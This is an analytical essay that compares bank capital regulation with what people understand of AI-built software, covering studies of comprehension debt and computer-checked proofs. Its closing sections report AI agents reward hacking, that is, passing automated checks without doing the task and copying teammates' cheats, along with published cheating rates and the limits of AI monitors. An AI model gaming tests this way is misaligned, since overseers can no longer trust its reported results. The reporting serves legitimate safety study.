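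After strict and simple changes, the fall in SRISK faded within about a year. Ellis and colleagues think that banks soon found other ways to take the same risks, and that complex rules made this harder. For strict and complex changes, the study's abstract gives a fall of 25 log points (about 22%), but the results section and conclusion both give 41 log points (about a third).

The researchers also report that the stricter rules had no detectable effect on total lending, but this is weak reassurance. For strict and complex changes, they estimate that private credit changed by −11 percentage points of GDP, with an interval from −21 to +2. A drop of 11 points would matter a great deal, and the data can't rule it out.

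### How far the finding supports complexity

The two effects in the table don't appear to differ significantly from each other, even though the effect of strict and complex changes is significant and the effect of strict and simple ones isn't. Their intervals overlap heavily, and the gap between the estimates is only about 0.9 standard errors if we judge by the widths of the intervals and treat the estimates as independent. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so the argument for complexity depends mostly on how long each effect lasted.

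The comparison also doesn't hold strictness constant, because a change just above the median and one many times stricter both count as strict. Among the Basel III changes, strictness and complexity scores had a correlation of about 0.9, so the complex changes were probably stricter too. Perotti (2026) also notes the large overlap between the two measures in *Stringency & Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, slides for a discussion of the study at a European Central Bank conference.

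The language model gave low complexity scores to limits on household borrowing, such as a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. The strict and simple group therefore probably contains many of these limits, while capital and liquidity rules dominate the complex group. This means the comparison is also not between leverage ratios and internal models. SRISK measures banks' shortage of capital, which a capital rule should reduce more than a mortgage cap does.

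Some of the scores are hard to believe. In 2007 Italy introduced a 35% risk weight for mortgages on owner-occupied homes, and this single number scored 7.8 for complexity. The main American rule implementing Basel III, a far larger document, scored 8.9. It is also odd to call the Italian change a tightening unless the new weight came with much stricter conditions, since the Basel I weight for mortgages was 50%.

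It is hard to tell what would have happened without the new rules, because governments tend to tighten regulation after a crisis, when bank shares are recovering and SRISK would fall anyway. Ellis and colleagues estimate this from countries and quarters with no regulatory change in the previous year or the following six months, and let each country respond differently to common shocks. But almost every country introduced Basel III between 2013 and 2016, so good comparisons are scarce in the years that matter most. Perotti considers a proper comparison impossible, and Ellis and colleagues call their estimates suggestive.

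SRISK also leaves out unlisted firms such as private credit funds. If strict and complex rules push risky lending towards these funds, SRISK will fall even if the financial system is no safer.

One of the study's examples suggests that coverage matters more than complexity. Ellis and colleagues cite work by Cetorelli and Kundu on American banking groups in 2015, when Basel III was taking effect. The groups moved capital out of their lightly regulated subsidiaries and into their banks. This raised the banks' capital ratios by 5 to 8 percentage points, but the groups had no more capital overall than before. Ellis and colleagues treat this as the kind of evasion that a simple rule allows. Yet they scored the American version of Basel III as the country's most complex regulatory change. The groups still found a gap, because the requirements on their banks did not stop them from weakening their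 other subsidiaries.

A rule that covers a whole group creates more work than one that covers only the bank, because every subsidiary has to report, but it isn't necessarily harder to understand. The study measures this work, not how hard the rules are to understand, so it can't show that rules work better when they are harder to understand. A fair reading is that strict rules last longer when they also cover the places where banks would otherwise move their risks, and that covering those places takes a lot of work.

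Perotti accepts that banks soon get around simpler rules, but would compensate by having supervisors intervene faster. They would watch four signals: the capital in a bank's accounts, its stress-test result, withdrawals of funding and market prices. If three of the four looked bad, supervisors would have to act, for instance by converting some of the bank's debt into shares. The combined test of Buckmann and colleagues flags a bank on any one signal, which is suitable for deciding whether to look more closely. Waiting for three signals makes more sense before a drastic step, although the warning may come later.

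### A floor under the models

The output floor combines a simple rule with a complex one in a different way. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the regulator's weights, and the second figure limits how low the first can go:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled figure) and (72.5% × standardised figure)

Bank A, from the first example of the two ratios, had total assets of 1,000 and standardised risk-weighted assets of 400. If its models reduce the second figure to 220, the bank still has to use the floor of 290. The models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets by more than 27.5%.

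The table adds a 3% leverage ratio and assumes that Bank B, which owns only company loans, also uses models to cut its figure by 45%. It leaves out the extra buffers that real banks need.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standardised risk-weighted assets | 400 | 1,000 |
| Modelled risk-weighted assets | 220 | 550 |
| Floor (72.5% of the standardised figure) | 290 | 725 |
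| Capital needed using models alone (8%) | 17.6 | 44 |
| Capital needed with the floor (8%) | 23.2 | 58 |
| Capital needed under the leverage ratio (3%) | 30 | 30 |
| Strictest requirement | 30 | 58 |

The floor makes no difference to Bank A, because the leverage ratio already requires more. For Bank B, the leverage ratio has no effect and the floor adds 14. The two simple rules therefore protect against errors at different banks. The leverage ratio matters most where the regulator's weights are low, and the floor matters most where those weights are high but the bank's models produce lower ones.

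Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further, which removes the incentive behind much of the under-reporting in Germany and America. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so high estimates in one part of the business can offset low ones in another. Bank A's standardised figure of 400 consists of 200 for mortgages and 200 for company loans. If its models give 200 for the mortgages and 90 for the company loans, the total is 290, exactly the floor. The floor then adds nothing to the total, even though the modelled figure for company loans is less than half the standardised one.

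A bank at the floor also faces the old problem of flat weights. If the standardised weight for a company loan is 100%, a new loan of 100 adds 72.5 to the bank's risk-weighted assets and requires 5.8 of capital. The requirement is the same for any two companies with that weight, even if one is far riskier by the bank's own model. The bank then has a reason to prefer the riskier company, which will pay more interest.

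### The rules in December 2026

American regulators have proposed to abolish banks' credit models instead of putting a floor under them. The largest banks now calculate two sets of risk-weighted ratios, one with the regulator's weights and one with their own models. The Federal Reserve's fact sheet *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (March 2026) describes a plan to move them to a single "expanded risk-based approach", in which the regulator sets the weights for loans. The weights would vary with details such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, a household's repayment history and a company's creditworthiness.

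The plan would also end the use of internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Banks would instead use a formula based on their volume of business.

Banks would still use internal models for market risk, but would replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Value-at-risk ignores how far losses might exceed it. Two portfolios could both have a value-at-risk of 10, even if one loses an average of 12 on its worst days and the other loses 50. Only expected shortfall would distinguish them. The regulators would also provide a standardised method as a fallback, and a similar arrangement could suit AI-built systems.

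Keeping models for trading and dropping them for loans makes some sense, because supervisors can check trading models against results much sooner. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the board in March that dropping the credit models was the proposal's biggest departure from international standards. She said it would leave American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign competitors.

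Overall, though, requirements would fall. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the proposals would cut the highest-quality capital the largest banks need by 2.4%, and capital requirements by 3% for other large banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. Together with the cut to the leverage ratio and changes to stress tests, required capital in the banking system would fall by about $117 billion, or a little under 6% of the capital banks hold. The staff expected only an immaterial rise in the probability of bank failures.

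One part of the package is stricter and would require banks with assets between roughly $100 billion and $700 billion to include more of their unrealised gains and losses on securities in their capital, over a five-year transition. This responds to the kind of problem that brought down Silicon Valley Bank, but it would not have covered that bank's $15 billion loss, because it excludes bonds that a bank intends to hold until repayment.

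The rules are not yet final. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve them this month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The board has scheduled its vote for December 10 (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*), and the final text could differ from the March proposals.

Britain and the European Union are keeping credit models and adding the output floor. Ellis and colleagues say the British version, Basel 3.1, leaves total capital requirements about the same. In the EU, the floor and new risk weights raise requirements for many large banks. The EU is also trying to simplify its rules. Elderson and Kindelán (2026) recount in *Fireside chat* that a task force published recommendations at the end of 2025 and the European Commission then began a consultation.

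Ellis and colleagues criticize the United States for loosening its rules more than it simplified them. That criticism is fair for the leverage cut, which tied a plain ratio to a complicated surcharge. It is less fair for the March proposals, under which large banks would no longer have to run credit models for their capital requirements or calculate every ratio twice.

### Simple or only standardised

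The American replacement is standardised but not simple. Bowman called the three proposals "complex, lengthy, and very detailed" while urging the board to support them. The operational-risk formula comes closest to a simple rule. The credit rules replace banks' own estimates with weights the regulator publishes, so a supervisor with the bank's loan data could reproduce the result and trace any loan's requirement to a line in the rulebook. An outside investor could not, because banks don't publish the value of every house they lend against.

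Banks would also still make some of the judgements. American law does not let bank rules rely on credit rating agencies, so a bank has to assess for itself whether a company is "investment grade" and qualifies for a risk weight of 65%. It could no longer save capital by lowering a default estimate from 0.20% to 0.15%, but it would save capital by classing a borderline company as investment grade. Mortgages offer a similar opportunity if the risk weight rises once a loan exceeds 80% of the house's value. A loan of 81 on a house worth 100 is just over that limit, but an appraiser who values the house at 101.25 brings the loan back to 80%.

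Standardised rules tend to grow as regulators try to close such gaps. Herring found that regulators added complexity with each round of reform as they tried to correct the weaknesses of the previous one, and that the resulting framework is opaque and costly to monitor. Perotti lists banks' requests for exemptions among the reasons simple rules become complicated.

Extra detail sometimes makes a rule harder to game. The surcharge on the largest American banks now moves in steps of half a percentage point, and some of its inputs are measured on a single day at the end of the year. A bank just above a threshold can cut its surcharge by half a point by shrinking for a few days in December. The March proposals would use steps of a tenth of a point and average those inputs over the year. The bank would have to collect more data, but shrinking for a few days would lower its surcharge very little.

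## What people understand of the systems AI builds

Even when a capital rule is long and complicated, some of the people who wrote it can usually explain why each part is there. When AI writes a program, there may be nobody who can do this. Understanding the program is also different from understanding the AI that wrote it, though people who complain about "opaque AI" often confuse the two.

The AI is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only parts of how it works. But what it builds may be ordinary code that a programmer can read line by line. A clear ten-line program is equally easy to read whether a person or an AI wrote it, and someone who fully understood the AI could still fail to understand a million lines of its code.

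The two questions merge when the product contains an AI model. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering. Some had seen their systems behave differently after a company updated the underlying model, although they had changed none of their own code. The questions are separate for ordinary code, which is the subject of most research on comprehension.

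### Three tests of a small game

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe. Two players take turns placing two symbols each on a five-by-five board, and a full row or column wins. The game is small enough to show how the three tests of legibility (explaining a system, predicting its behaviour and changing it safely) can give different results.

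Suppose the program numbers the moves from zero, halves the move number and rounds down. If the result is even, it is A's turn, and if it is odd, it is B's. A student who says that moves 0 and 1 belong to A, and moves 2 and 3 to B, has explained the rule. To test prediction, we ask who places the last symbol if the board fills up. The board has 25 squares, so the last move is number 24. Half of 24 is 12, which is even, so A places the last symbol.

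To test whether the student can change the program safely, we ask for a Reset button. The student may clear the board but forget to set the move counter back to zero. Then, if someone presses the button after six moves, B starts the next game. If the program declares a tie when the counter reaches 25, it will also end that game with six squares still empty. So a student can explain and predict the turn rule correctly and still break the program by missing its connection to the tie rule. Another student might get a working button from an AI agent and be unable to explain any of the code.

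In the experiment, half of the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Balepur and colleagues did not tell the students that a test would follow. They then asked each student up to 12 questions about their own code, covering what was in it, what parts of it were for, and what would happen if a part changed. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games, with only the chatbot to help.

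The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were worse at remembering their code and explaining its purpose. They were not clearly worse at predicting the effect of a change, though each student got at most three questions of that kind. They also extended their games about as well as the chatbot users.

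That last result is less reassuring because the agent users started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse in the comparison. Students who understood their code better also extended it better. A successful change can therefore reflect good code as much as a programmer's understanding of it.

### Own code, AI-assisted code and unfamiliar code

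*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 that compared how well the same people understood code they had written alone, code they had produced with AI, and code they had never seen. It analyses results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. The three short Java tasks were removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant did one task alone and one with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The task used for each condition varied between participants.

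The researchers also hid the purpose of the experiment so that nobody would study the code unusually closely. Participants read the task before learning whether they could use the AI, and their programs had to pass a set of tests. The experimenter then planted four faults in each program and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without AI or other tools.

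| | Written alone | Produced with AI | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted for experience, task and order | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found faults that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants found 124 of the 140 faults in their own code and 112 of 140 in the AI-assisted code, a difference of about one fault for every three people. After adjustment, they spent about 22% less time per fault on their own code. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be negligible or large.

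The gap between AI-assisted and unfamiliar code was much wider. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting the code together seem to build a fair amount of understanding. But participants had spent about 15 minutes on the AI-assisted task and only read the description of the unfamiliar one, so some of their advantage with the AI-assisted code may have come from knowing the problem rather than the code.

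Memory accounts for much of the benefit of writing code oneself. The percentages in the table imply that participants found roughly 74 faults in their own code by remembering the original and 50 by other means. In the AI-assisted code, they found about 38 from memory and 74 by other means. Someone who remembers a plus sign can notice that it has become a minus sign without knowing why the plus was right. The experiment can't show how much of the advantage would remain after six months, when the person who wrote the code has forgotten the details too.

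The AI also saved participants about ten minutes per program. They took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write one alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with AI. The search for faults then took 30 seconds longer, so they would have to repeat it about 20 times to lose the time they had saved. This estimate leaves out the effects of the faults they missed.

Oertel and colleagues also found, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts, and kept more of the AI's code, took longer to find each fault. In interviews, all agreed that they generally understood AI-generated code less well than their own. Ten admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially, and one of them called it "a problem for my future self".

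The programs were tiny, and participants searched for faults in the same session. They used a chatbot, not an agent, and the model behind it, Qwen3-32B, was much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Oertel and colleagues think a better model could change the result in either direction. People would correct its code less often and so learn less from it, but the code might also be closer to what they expected.

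### Asking for answers or for explanations

A widely reported finding from January 2026, that AI lowers developers' comprehension scores by 17%, concerns a different kind of understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

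Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group's average was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, and the AI group was not significantly faster.

The quiz tested developers' knowledge of the library, not of the programs they had just written. Its results still matter for legibility, because a system is legible only if competent people are available to read it. If programmers learn less from their work, the same code becomes harder for them to understand.

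Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked.

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then delegated | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
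| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are very small, and the developers chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. But other experiments also suggest that asking for explanations helps. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI during a learning session did better on a later test taken without AI. The session alone raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the test rules, but the gain was still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations after the researchers excluded rule-breakers.

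*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares such experiments and reports that people who asked AI to explain concepts kept their gains, while people who used it to generate text lost theirs when they had to work without it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help made people perform worse later without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

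AI can also make people more productive without changing what they understand. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they worked faster and passed more tests, but their comprehension scores did not improve significantly, even though they already knew the application a little by then. But 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect on comprehension in either direction.

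Students with higher comprehension in that study went straight from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as the others. Similarly, in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, agent users who approved each file's changes separately scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. The careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the average chatbot user.

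### What a team understands between its members

These experiments test one person at a time, but nobody understands, or needs to understand, the whole of a large system. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) argues that a team needs enough shared understanding to change its system safely and coordinate the work.

Suppose five programmers maintain a system with ten parts, and each understands a different two. Together they understand all of it, as long as they know whom to ask and somebody understands how the parts fit together. Now each programmer lets an AI rewrite one of their two parts without following the changes. No one understands five of the ten parts any more, although the same people still work there and every test may pass. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, where a gap in one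 person's knowledge becomes a problem when no colleague can fill it.

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the essential part of a program is a theory in its makers' heads. By "theory" he meant the knowledge that lets them explain what the program does, modify it, and find the cause when it fails. Code and documentation can't fully record that knowledge, so in Naur's view a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up.

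With AI-written code, people may never have had a theory to lose. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, distinguishes this from having a theory that was once correct but is now out of date. In Ginac's example, an engineer designed a payment service to recognise repeated requests by an identifying key. Over six months she approves a series of AI-generated changes, one of which alters where the service creates the key. Each retry now gets a new key, so the service treats it as a new request and customers pay twice. She looks first at the check she designed, which still works, because she is relying on an understanding of the service that was correct before the changes.

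The example is invented. The experiments support the idea that people who delegate often don't form a theory, but they don't measure how quickly an expert's theory goes out of date.

Researchers also disagree about how to restore lost understanding. Storey suggests that a team could have an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design, since generating code now takes little effort. Ginac thinks regenerating code makes the problem worse, because people used to gain understanding by working out the solution, and the agent now does that for them. Ginac's objection is convincing if the team merely accepts the new version, but its members may learn something if they have to choose the new design and explain the differences.

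### How comprehension debt builds up

Comprehension debt, which some researchers call cognitive debt, is the gap between what a team understands of its system and what it needs to understand to maintain it. Like borrowing money, taking on this debt can be sensible, because the team gets working code sooner and studies it later if it needs to change the code.

Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, looked for the causes of comprehension debt in 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish undergraduates, who spent eight weeks building software in teams. Some students added AI-generated code without understanding it. Others got suggestions that didn't fit, because the AI had no access to the rest of the project. Relying on AI also led students to practise less, and some then lacked the knowledge to notice its mistakes.

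One student accepted code that worked, but later struggled with even the simplest syntax when the code needed changing. Other students used AI to reduce the debt, by asking it to explain code or by rewriting its suggestions until they understood them. The diaries show what students noticed and chose to report. Ahmad did not test their understanding or measure how common each pattern was.

Storey describes a similar case from an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, one student team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

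Professional developers report the same problem on a larger scale. One told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and now reach 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up on reading them. Another knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt unable to stop and remove it. These developers were aware of the debt. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment also seemed to have some sense of how well they understood the code, since those who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. Managers may find the debt harder to see. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources, mostly by practitioners, and concluded that it can grow unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests.

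Some teams respond by handing maintenance back to the AI. When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, they ask an agent to find and fix it, then rerun the tests. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often teams do this. In their survey of 80 practitioners, 53.9% rated the practice effective, the lowest rating of the 12 practices in the survey. Handing back maintenance can keep a system running, but the team learns little and depends more on the AI next time.

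All 20 interviewees build AI agents for software engineering, and 15 of them worked at large technology companies, so their experience may not be typical of other software teams.

### What AI has changed

Programmers worked with code they didn't fully understand long before AI. They copied solutions from websites, used libraries whose workings they didn't know, and inherited systems from people who had left. Storey and Tavantzis and colleagues agree that what is new is how fast this gap in understanding can grow.

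Before AI, a team could add code only as fast as its members could write or copy it, and whoever wrote the code usually understood at least some of it at the time. AI has removed that limit. One developer told Lyu and colleagues that he had written no code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. At another interviewee's organization, AI-generated code was on course to grow from about 4 million lines a year to 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. Lines of code are a crude measure, and some of these are probably duplicates or unused, but people do not have 45 times as much time to read code.

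Companies will probably have more trouble with failures in software they don't understand, but no study has shown this yet. Ginac discusses Amazon, which made its AI coding tool Kiro the recommended choice for its developers in November 2025. One of Amazon's cloud services was interrupted in December, and its online shop went down for about six hours on March 5, 2026.

Amazon blamed the December interruption on misconfigured access controls. It said that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal page. The public record also doesn't show how well the engineers understood the code.

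Ginac proposes measuring what engineers understand about each part of a system before anything fails. Researchers could then check whether failures in poorly understood parts take longer to diagnose, after allowing for complexity, staff turnover and the severity of the incident. The proposal is only a sketch, and nobody has carried it out.

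## Which banking lessons apply to AI-built systems

No study has yet shown that software fails more often when people don't understand it, so the case for limiting the complexity of AI-built systems rests partly on experience elsewhere. Bank regulation is one source, because banks' complex models went wrong in ways that researchers have measured. The argument from banks to AI has three premises:

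1. Complex models fail when data are few.
2. Whoever builds the model gains from what it reports.
3. The overseer cannot recompute the result.

All three premises were broadly true of banks' internal models, and regulators responded by restricting the models or putting simpler rules beside them. The premises hold only in part for AI-built systems. They may still justify a limit on complexity, but they support one less directly than they support a leverage ratio for banks.

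### Designs fitted to their tests

Banks fit a credit model to past defaults, and an AI agent similarly fits a program to a set of tests when it revises the program until it passes them. The program can pass the tests without doing what its users need. Suppose a shop wants to charge 5 for delivery on orders up to 50 and nothing on larger ones, and the tests cover orders of 20, 40 and 80. A program that sets the limit at 70 passes all three tests, and so does one that only stores the three answers.

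A program can usually meet far more situations than its tests cover. A program with 20 yes-or-no conditions has 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, so 2,000 tests cover at most 0.2% of them. That figure overstates the danger, because most conditions in a well-built program don't affect one another. But somebody has to know which ones do, and programmers usually find out by reading the code.

Some agents don't try to solve the general problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents had any teammate's work to copy, 33% cheated by getting past the automated check without properly doing the task.

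Unlike banks, developers can remedy a lack of data by generating more. Nobody can arrange more banking crises, but a developer can run a million tests overnight and hide some of them from the agent. Suppose *n* hidden tests, drawn at random from real use, all pass. If the program's true failure rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If 3,000 such tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the program fails less than 0.1% of the time.

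That guarantee still allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. It also stops holding if customers start to use the system differently, or if the agent revises its program after seeing the hidden results. So the lesson about scarce data applies to AI-built systems mainly in rare or new conditions, and much less in everyday use.

### Why large networks don't overfit as expected

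The neural networks behind these agents seem to contradict the lesson. They have billions of parameters, in some cases more than the number of training examples, so on a simple reading of bias and variance they should overfit badly. Yet they often do well on examples they have never seen.

Part of the answer is that language models learn from enormous amounts of text, whereas a bank's records cover one or two crises. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to overfitting, because it matters how they are fitted. In the earlier example of two kinds of loan, with average losses of 2% and 4%, the regulator assumed 3% for both and the bank estimated each average from five years of data.

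A more cautious bank could start from 3% and move each estimate only a sixth of the way towards what its data suggest. Its model has exactly as many parameters as the first bank's, but its expected squared error is much smaller:

squared error = (5/6 × 1)² + (1/6)² × 5 = 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83

| Approach | Error if the true averages are 2% and 4% | Error if they are 1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator assumes 3% for both | 1 | 4 |
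| Bank relies on its data alone | 5 | 5 |
| Bank moves a sixth of the way from 3% | 0.83 | 2.92 |

Training appears to restrain large networks in a similar way, by favouring moderate solutions among the many that would fit the data, although researchers can't fully explain why.

The success of large neural networks weakens one step in the case against internal models, because it shows that we can't extrapolate how much data a model needs from its number of parameters. Haldane and Madouros did this when they reasoned that if a method for choosing investments needs 250 years of data to beat an equal split, a rulebook with millions of parameters would need unimaginably more.

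It doesn't make the capital models reliable, though, because careful fitting can't make up for crises missing from the data. It also doesn't show that any particular AI-built program is sound. The network may have learned from trillions of words, but the only evidence about the program it just wrote is a few dozen tests.

### Who gains when the tests pass

Banks that reported lower risk needed less capital, and the German loan records show that their estimates tended to understate risk. A software company similarly benefits when its tests pass, because it can then ship the product and get paid, while its customers suffer part of the harm from any faults. This incentive is weaker when the company runs the software itself and suffers the outages.

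An AI agent doesn't get paid, but its developer may have trained it by rewarding it for passing automated checks. It can then learn to satisfy the checks instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the four models most recently added as of early December 2026, that share ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

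Even the lowest cheating rate matters when agents do many tasks. If cheating is equally likely in every run, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 55% chance of cheating at least once when a company gives it 100 tasks. Real work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than these scenarios do.

The spread between models points to a difference from banking. Regulators couldn't change bankers' interest in low capital requirements, but AI developers can change how they train a model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tests, but more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. The institute infers that training methods have a large influence on cheating.

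Accepting whichever programs pass the tests can let many faulty ones into a system even if no agent cheats, much as a bank understates risk by choosing whichever of five defensible credit models gives the lowest estimate. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at hard tasks, 20 of them are correct, and the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones. The developer accepts the 20 correct programs and 8 faulty ones, so 29% of the accepted programs are faulty. On easier tasks, where 80 of the 100 attempts are correct, the same tests let through only 2 faulty programs, or 2.4% of those accepted. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct when the agent finds the task harder.

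### AI reviewers and computer-checked proofs

An investor can't recompute a capital requirement that a bank calculates with its own model, because the bank keeps the model and data private. An overseer with access to an AI-built program can usually rerun it and get the same result, but will have difficulty telling whether that result is right when the program is too long for anyone to read.

Another AI could help by doing the reading, but it would make mistakes too. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in records of its tests, and warns that the monitor may have missed some cases. Its staff still review the records by hand before publishing results about a model's abilities. Adding reviewers helps only if their mistakes differ. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but if they learned from the same data and tend to miss the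 same faults, they could still miss nearly 10%.

Rejecting bad work may not be enough either. In Vaid's experiments, agents could see what their teammates had submitted, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A developer would do better to keep rejected work out of the shared record.

A computer-checked proof avoids most of these problems because checking it requires no judgement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof assistant such as Lean verifies every logical step, however trivial, by a fixed procedure. An overseer doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

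The largest example so far is a theorem about groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, for instance, form a group. Every finite group breaks down into "simple" groups, and the classification of finite simple groups lists them all as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math completed a version in October 2026 that Lean had checked from beginning to end. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

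Someone who read ten of those lines a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 36 years to finish. Yet the result is more certain than before. The project found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correction, and many minor errors. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the team found an issue in the published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and used a different route.

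So people can be sure that a result is correct without understanding how an AI reached it. That is a serious counterexample to the claim that overseers must be able to follow the work. But checking the result takes more than a hand calculation. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory when trying to check it. Anthropic then lent the mathematician a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

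### What a proof leaves for people to understand

People still need to understand the statement the computer proved and decide whether it is the one they wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a version in Lean that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would come to light.

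A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the proof had passed could easily have assumed so.

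The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Our imaginary reader could read them in little more than a day, but understanding them would take much longer. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and thought the proof itself was the best evidence that they were correct. If one definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a proof that every simple group is on the list would not detect an extra group added by mistake.

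Software developers face the same problem when they write down what a program should do. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a payment service never charges a customer twice for one request. A service that never charges anyone satisfies that requirement. The developer can also require a charge for every valid request, but must then define when two messages count as the same request. The error in Ginac's imaginary payment service was in that definition.

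The classification is an unusually favourable case because its statement is much shorter than its proof. A requirement that one customer can never read another's files is also short. But the full requirements for tax software include the tax code, and people may understand those requirements no better than the program.

A proof can therefore replace part of legibility. People can predict the behaviour that the proven statement covers, and they can change the program safely in those respects by having the computer check a new proof. But the proof doesn't give them an explanation of how the program works, or any information about behaviour that the statement leaves out.

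### Machine learning in banks' credit models

The two subjects overlap when banks use machine learning to set their own capital requirements. A traditional credit model is a regression with a modest number of inputs. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of decision trees or use a neural network, and even its builders may not be able to explain why it rates one company as riskier than another.

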